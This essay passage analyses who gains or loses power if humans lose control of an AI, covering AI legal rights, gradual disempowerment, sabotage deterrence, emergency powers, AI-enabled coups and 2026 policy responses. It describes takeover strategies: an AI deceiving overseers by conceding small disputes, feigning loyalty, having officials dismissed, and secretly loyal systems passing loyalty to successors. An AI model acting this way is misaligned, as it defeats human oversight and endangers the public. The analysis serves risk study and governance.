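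Rights could also help an AI gain control of governments and companies. It would no longer need human directors to hold its money and could openly buy the firms it depended on. To address this, Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI from improving itself without human oversight and from spending its money on weapons or political influence, with heavy penalties for violations. Enforcement would depend on reliable courts and regulators, so the duties would have little effect if judges relied on the same AI to interpret the law.

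The model also treats humanity as a single player, but a real AI could keep its contracts with the companies that ran its power stations and cheat everyone else. Those companies would have little reason to object until the AI no longer needed them.

If the proposal did work, humans and the AI would need somebody impartial to settle their disputes. A court that could rule against the AI, and get the ruling carried out, would therefore have real power over it. That would last only while the AI gained more from trade than from conquest. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would make no difference if the AI were strong enough to win with almost no losses.

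### States that stop needing people

An AI that rules through institutions does so because it needs the people in them. Kulveit and colleagues worry about the opposite, that states and companies will survive but stop needing people. This could happen without any AI escaping or seeking power. The competitive pressure that Aguirre describes would be enough if it applied to jobs as well as decisions.

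Their argument starts from why states serve their citizens. Elections are one reason, but they think states' dependence on their citizens may matter more. Governments need taxes, and in the United States about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. They need soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Their need for educated workers and willing recruits has historically given them reasons to build schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of the work, funded the state through taxes on its profits and ran the security forces, all these pressures would weaken together.

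Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their people. The comparison is helpful, but these states vary. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a democracy, though it had strong institutions before it found the oil and still taxes wages. Oil states may also be a limited guide, since even they need human police.

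The obvious remedies could make matters worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend less on the economy but more on the government. Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

People would probably lose power in a different order in the two cases. If an uncontrolled AI worked through the state, the president and the heads of large companies would lose power first, because the AI would gain most from controlling their decisions. Tax inspectors and engineers might remain useful to it for years. In gradual disempowerment, ordinary workers and voters would lose influence first, while leaders, with fewer people to answer to, might for a time be more powerful than before.

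One situation could also lead to the other, as in the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues. An AI with aims of its own becomes a trusted adviser to the US government, reaches an agreement with its Chinese counterpart and oversees the construction of a robot economy. People prosper and governments stay in office until the AI no longer needs them, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. The story isn't evidence that any of this will happen, but it describes a sequence in which officials could find each step reasonable, since every handover of authority seems to bring wealth or security. In the bargaining model's terms, people accept good deals while *p* is rising and have nothing to bargain with at the end.

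### Can they refuse, and can they reverse?

To an outside observer, a minister who uses an AI as an adviser looks much like one who is under its control, because both usually follow its advice and sign the resulting orders. An officeholder has meaningful power if they can refuse the AI's advice and reverse what it has already done.

| Officeholder | Can they refuse? | Can they reverse? |
|---|---|---|
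| Mir Jafar as nawab of Bengal | Only until the Company replaced him | No |
| Minister with independent staff and a second source of advice | Yes | Yes, at some cost |
| Minister whose department can no longer work without the AI | Yes, for new decisions | No |
| Director of a firm that holds an AI's money | Yes, while the AI needs the firm | Partly, by keeping the money |

An official holds political power only if her refusal changes the result. Suppose a minister rejects a plan, the AI has her dismissed, and her successor approves it. She was free to refuse, but her refusal only delayed the plan. The same applies if she wins the argument but the AI gets what it wants through another ministry.

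Governments could test whether an AI was ruling through them by overruling it on something it cared about. A president who rejected its choice of ambassador would learn very little, because a clever AI would let people win small disputes to keep them confident. Cutting its computing power by 10% for a month would be more informative, as long as someone read the electricity meter in person to confirm the cut. To test whether they could reverse an earlier handover, officials could run tax collection or hospital supplies without the AI for a month and see what failed.

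Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. These figures would give some warning, but a company could leave 90% of its decisions to an AI and still be able to take them back, while another that delegated only 10% might have given up the ones that mattered. A practice month without the AI would show whether an organization could still take its decisions back. But the exercise would become more expensive every year that a department went without its own analysts, and an AI adviser with a nearly perfect record would have good arguments for cancelling it.

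## If control is lost only in part, or is regained, who comes out stronger?

If people contain an uncontrolled AI, or hold it off without defeating it, human institutions still matter, but the crisis can shift power between them. Some countries would lose more than others. Within each country, presidents, armies and AI developers could gain or lose authority.

### Which countries would gain

The United States has the largest data centres, so in a short crisis much would depend on its decisions, and other governments might offer it concessions in return for switching machines off. But a host country also bears much of the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's economic power to depend on how many advanced chips it has and how capable the AI running on them is, because AI agents turn capital into labour. If so, a country that destroys its own chips loses part of its workforce. Suppose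 one country has 70% of the world's AI chips and its rival has 15%. If the first destroys half of its chips to stop an AI, it goes from having 4.7 times as many as its rival to 2.3 times as many. It would therefore prefer a shutdown it could reverse, and might hesitate too long before trying anything harsher.

Chip makers would matter little in a week-long crisis, but over months or years they could decide who replaced lost machines first. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but it relies on Dutch equipment and largely American designs, so it could not keep up the supply alone. Its factories would also be a target for an AI trying to get chips and for any government trying to keep them from someone else.

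Nuclear weapons would do little against the AI but would still deter other states from exploiting a country whose networks had failed. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could weaken this protection by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that make retaliation possible. A country that came out of the crisis in control of an AI that could do this could threaten nuclear-armed rivals that had felt safe before.

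In a contested outcome, the most valuable asset is probably capable AI that still obeys people, provided its owners are willing to risk running it. If American developers shut down their best models because they might share a fault with the escaped one, but Chinese developers kept theirs running, China could take the lead without improving its models. Each government would want the other to shut down first, even if both thought a joint shutdown was safest.

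Countries that depend little on networks would gain only in relative terms. Suppose a highly networked country's output falls 30%, from 100 to 70, while a less networked neighbour's falls 5%, from 20 to 19. The neighbour is poorer than before, but the larger economy is now 3.7 times the size of the neighbour's instead of 5 times. Most of that gain would disappear once the networks were working again.

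The United States seems best placed if people contain the AI quickly. The country's position is less certain in a longer contest, because many of the leading developers are American and the escape could easily happen in the United States.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Governments might also try to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds or its AI escapes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of having its AI projects sabotaged deters each state from bidding for AI dominance. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply.

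If a state loses control of a superintelligence it is building, the AI threatens everyone, and if the state keeps control, it can dictate terms to other states. Those states therefore have reason to disable the project early, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

A rival could escalate sabotage in steps. Its spies would begin by reading a developer's internal messages. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that wasn't enough, the rival could openly attack cooling systems and power plants with cyberweapons, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. These attacks would be hard to defend against. Hendrycks and colleagues write that missiles can reach any data centre above ground, and that building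 one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders could still sabotage an underground data centre.

To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate and to allow inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary services for customers. They point to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable.

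*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by three RAND researchers, is one critique of the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that is hard to mistake, whereas sabotage of an AI project would have to come before any harm and would depend on a guess about what a rival's engineers were close to building. The decisive advance might be in software, which satellites can't detect.

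A very large prize also makes deterrence harder. If a government values dominance at 10 and the loss of a sabotaged project at 1, racing is worthwhile on average unless rivals have at least a 91% chance of stopping it. Three rivals that each had an independent 50% chance would stop it 87.5% of the time, which is not quite enough. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would be easier to deter. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect that leaders might accept more than a 10% risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. By comparison, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere.

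They also argue that the alternatives are worse. They think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger the pause, and nobody could check whether others were complying. MAIM needs checks too, since a state that cannot see a project does not know when to sabotage it. But the threat of sabotage might give rivals a reason to admit inspectors, and so support a treaty rather than replace one.

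### Would the threat help after an escape?

The theory of Hendrycks and colleagues is mainly about prevention, because the threat works on leaders who can still decide not to build something. Once an AI has escaped, its developer's government cannot call it back, however much it fears an attack. They themselves write that if a single powerful AI gets loose, "there may be no wrestling back control".

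Some preparations would still be useful. A government that had mapped a rival's data centres and developed ways to disable them could use the same plans against the AI, ideally with the rival's permission. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project together. In a crisis, these would be much safer than bombing, as long as the AI was still on machines the switches controlled.

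The threat could also do harm, because a government that expects other countries to bomb its data centres has a strong reason to hide an escape and try to contain the AI alone. Even a day's delay could be decisive against an AI that spreads quickly. Rivals could reduce this danger by promising to help any country that reports an escape promptly and to attack only those that hide one. The promise might not be believable, since bombing the data centres would also weaken a competitor.

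Covert sabotage would confuse investigators too. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs are so unpredictable that sabotage can be mistaken for an ordinary fault. Tampering with a data centre by an uncontrolled AI would look much like this sabotage, so the victim might blame its rival. The two governments might need their incident channel just to establish that neither was responsible.

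### Emergency powers

Within a country, the executive would probably gain power first, because it can act the same day, whereas parliaments have to meet and courts have to wait for a case.

US governors may already have more power over AI than most people realise. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, notes that many state emergency laws were written for floods, fires and enemy attacks but cover almost any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring an emergency, many governors can suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. A governor with these powers could try to take over a data centre without waiting for a new law.

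A president might try the same with less legal support. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The owners got their mills back after about two months, but an AI crisis might be over sooner, so an illegal seizure could still achieve its purpose.

The armed forces would gain influence if they had to guard data centres or take over communications, and they could keep much of what they did secret. Legislators would then find it hard to judge whether the emergency was real or had ended.

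Governments would also want to know where every advanced chip was. Hendrycks and colleagues propose requiring buyers to hold licences and report any resale, and using cameras to confirm that the chips are still on site. A chip could estimate its location from the time signals took to reach several known points, and it could be designed to stop working unless its supplier regularly renewed its permission to run. Because such a system could also help deny an uncontrolled AI the use of chips, demand for it would be strong after an escape. Any government that took over granting permission would have power over every company that needed the chips.

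Nationalisation already had supporters in 2026. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), Ackerman argued from the left that oligarchs should not own what he called a weapon of mass destruction. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accused Republicans of hypocrisy for giving the federal government stakes in private companies. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed government control and observed that every major technological revolution prompts calls for it.

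A government that owned a developer would have its weights and could give orders to its engineers, though it couldn't make them stay. It would also be responsible for the next escape, and the public would lose an independent party that could contradict the official account. A government can reduce its dependence on developers without owning one. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, a US national security memorandum tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt models from several suppliers so that they don't rely on a single company.

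### Do governments give the power back?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments give back only part of the power they gain in a crisis. In his account of American history, the government expands during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but stays larger than it would otherwise have been, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. Officials want to keep their new programmes, and the public gets used to things it would once have rejected.

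A government can come out of an emergency with more power than it had before. The US government took control of the railways in December 1917 and returned them to their owners in 1920, but a law passed that year gave regulators more power over them than they had before the First World War. US employers began withholding income tax from wages in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and they still do.

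Federal spending is a less clear example of a ratchet. It rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% by 1948. By 1953, during the Korean War and the Cold War, it was back up to about 20%. This counts as a ratchet only if the later rise came from the Second World War rather than from the new conflicts.

The COVID-19 pandemic provides evidence against Higgs's claim. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them, and Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits. Governors in these states came out of the crisis with less emergency power than they had before. The Cato Institute stresses that the limits came only after governors had used the powers.

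Governments might keep more of their emergency powers after an AI emergency than after a pandemic, because it would be harder to declare the emergency over. Falling case numbers show that a pandemic is easing, but nobody can prove that the last dormant copy of an AI is gone. Seized data centres would still probably go back to their owners, as the railways did, because those companies would have the money, lawyers and motivation to fight for them. The monitoring would probably continue, because few people would campaign as hard against a chip register that barely affected them.

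The Cato Institute wants legislatures to set limits on emergency powers in advance. Declaring an emergency would require an objective finding, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company involved, and the emergency would lapse unless lawmakers approved it within a short period, such as 14 days. Officials would not get the most sweeping powers, such as commandeering property. Withholding that power could be a mistake if an owner refused to disconnect a site where an AI was running. A narrower law could let officials switch the machines off but not take them over. That would be enough for containment and much less useful to a leader who wanted the computing power.

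### An emergency as an opening for a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to take over a state. The main candidates are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers to obey them, and this limits what they can do. AI that could do those people's jobs would remove that need.

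Forethought describes three ways in which AI could make this possible. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that obeyed only them. They could also build systems that were secretly loyal to them. For example, a chief executive whose engineers were obedient AIs could order them to build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to its successors. Eventually an army could buy these systems without knowing about the loyalty and put them in charge of its weapons. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack military robots. They might need to control only a fraction of the armed forces, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

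A loss-of-control emergency could help a head of state at each stage of seizing power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a foreign rival pushes an army to replace soldiers with robots quickly. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. An attack on the country by an uncontrolled AI could create the same urgency.

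Secrecy also creates an opportunity to seize power. Restricting the newest models to a few trusted people would be a sensible way to keep an uncontrolled AI from stealing them, but it would also give those people the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Merging the leading developers into one government project would do the same. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher with a single project and advises against one unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, but many people would say it was necessary during a loss of control.

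The emergency could also be a pretext. A president could blame an escaped AI for an attack by the president's own systems, then suspend elections or arrest opponents, accusing them of helping the AI. Because attribution is difficult, the public might be unable to tell who was responsible. Outside experts with access to the evidence would be the best protection, but a government planning a coup would try to deny them that access.

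This might not work. A country that had just lost control of an AI might refuse to let AI run its army, and officers would have good reason to object. Forethought also assumes systems far more capable than those of 2025, and two of its three routes require institutions such as armies to use them widely.

A coup could end in a loss of control. Plotters might seize power with the help of an AI that only pretended to be loyal, then lose that power to the AI. The person who had seemed to gain most from the crisis would then have ruled only briefly.

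Some measures that would help contain an AI could also help plotters. Suppose five officials hold keys to a system that can switch off every advanced chip in the country, and a plotter is as likely to win over each official as the AI was to win over each of the five engineers in the earlier example. If any one key is enough, there is a 67% chance that the plotter could shut down everyone else's AI. If all five are needed, there is the same chance that the plotter could block a necessary shutdown. If the system needs three keys, both chances fall to about 6%. Forethought recommends dividing power similarly in the armed forces, by buying AI from several companies and never letting one person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

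### How governments responded in 2026

The incidents of 2026 did far less damage than the emergencies imagined above, but they show what governments try first. In late September leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety, though President Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials met six of the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Their boards will also aim to have independent committees review compliance by then. The companies choose and pay the auditors, so they keep most of the power over how closely anyone checks them.

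Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Clayton has taken a firmer tone. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of AI that hacks websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. But the task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so they are not due until February. Daws (2026) writes in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety standards.

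In October the task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. That demand seems to have had little legal force, because the task force's charter reportedly leaves open whether the law should require developers to report breaches and hacks (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that an under secretary of war is designing the reporting process and that the incident guidance three federal agencies published that month is voluntary. Security officials have therefore gained influence within the government faster than the government has gained power over developers.

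Other authorities can do more. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Unlike the accord, an FTC investigation can lead to binding orders. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of general-purpose models, fine them and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

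These laws made little difference to the attack on Hugging Face. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified the European authorities, but that European rules do not require an independent investigation. California officials said the attack did not meet the threshold at which companies have to report an incident.

California may soon go further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published expert recommendations that would let the state order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026). Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and state officials might assign auditors so that developers could not choose their own. The state could also cap the use of AI to build its successors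 (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). These are still proposals, but in the same week the state's attorney general sued OpenAI under existing law over cyberattacks by its agents.

UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review and plans a new AI safety regulator. The government will also consider mandatory incident reports and a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The review followed a June incident in which an OpenAI agent gained access to data from a government agency. OpenAI learned of it in August but did not tell the government until mid-September.

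Some developers are asking for stricter rules than the US government has been willing to impose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 30 November federal legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that he also suggested giving the government power to block training or releases. It found "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after his first appeal.

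David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture" because large developers could afford the fixed costs of compliance and smaller ones could not. If he is right, large developers would lose some freedom to the state but gain an advantage over smaller competitors. The cost to small companies is a real problem, but it doesn't justify leaving the most capable models unregulated, and lawmakers could partly address it by applying the strictest rules only to those models.

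Congress may be readier to act than the president. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. If all Democrats supported a bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to pass the Senate. Overriding a veto would take eleven Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks strong AI legislation would struggle to get enough votes to override a veto, but sees signs that measures on incident reporting and kill switches might get them.

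By early December 2026, the US government had mostly left power with the developers, who still decided what to train, when to pause and, to a large extent, what to disclose. The government had used its power most forcefully against Anthropic, to get fewer restrictions on a model. This is weak evidence about what would follow a disaster, since Higgs drew his examples from wars and economic depression. After an incident that killed thousands of people, the veto might no longer be an obstacle, and lawmakers in a hurry would probably start with whatever proposals were already written.
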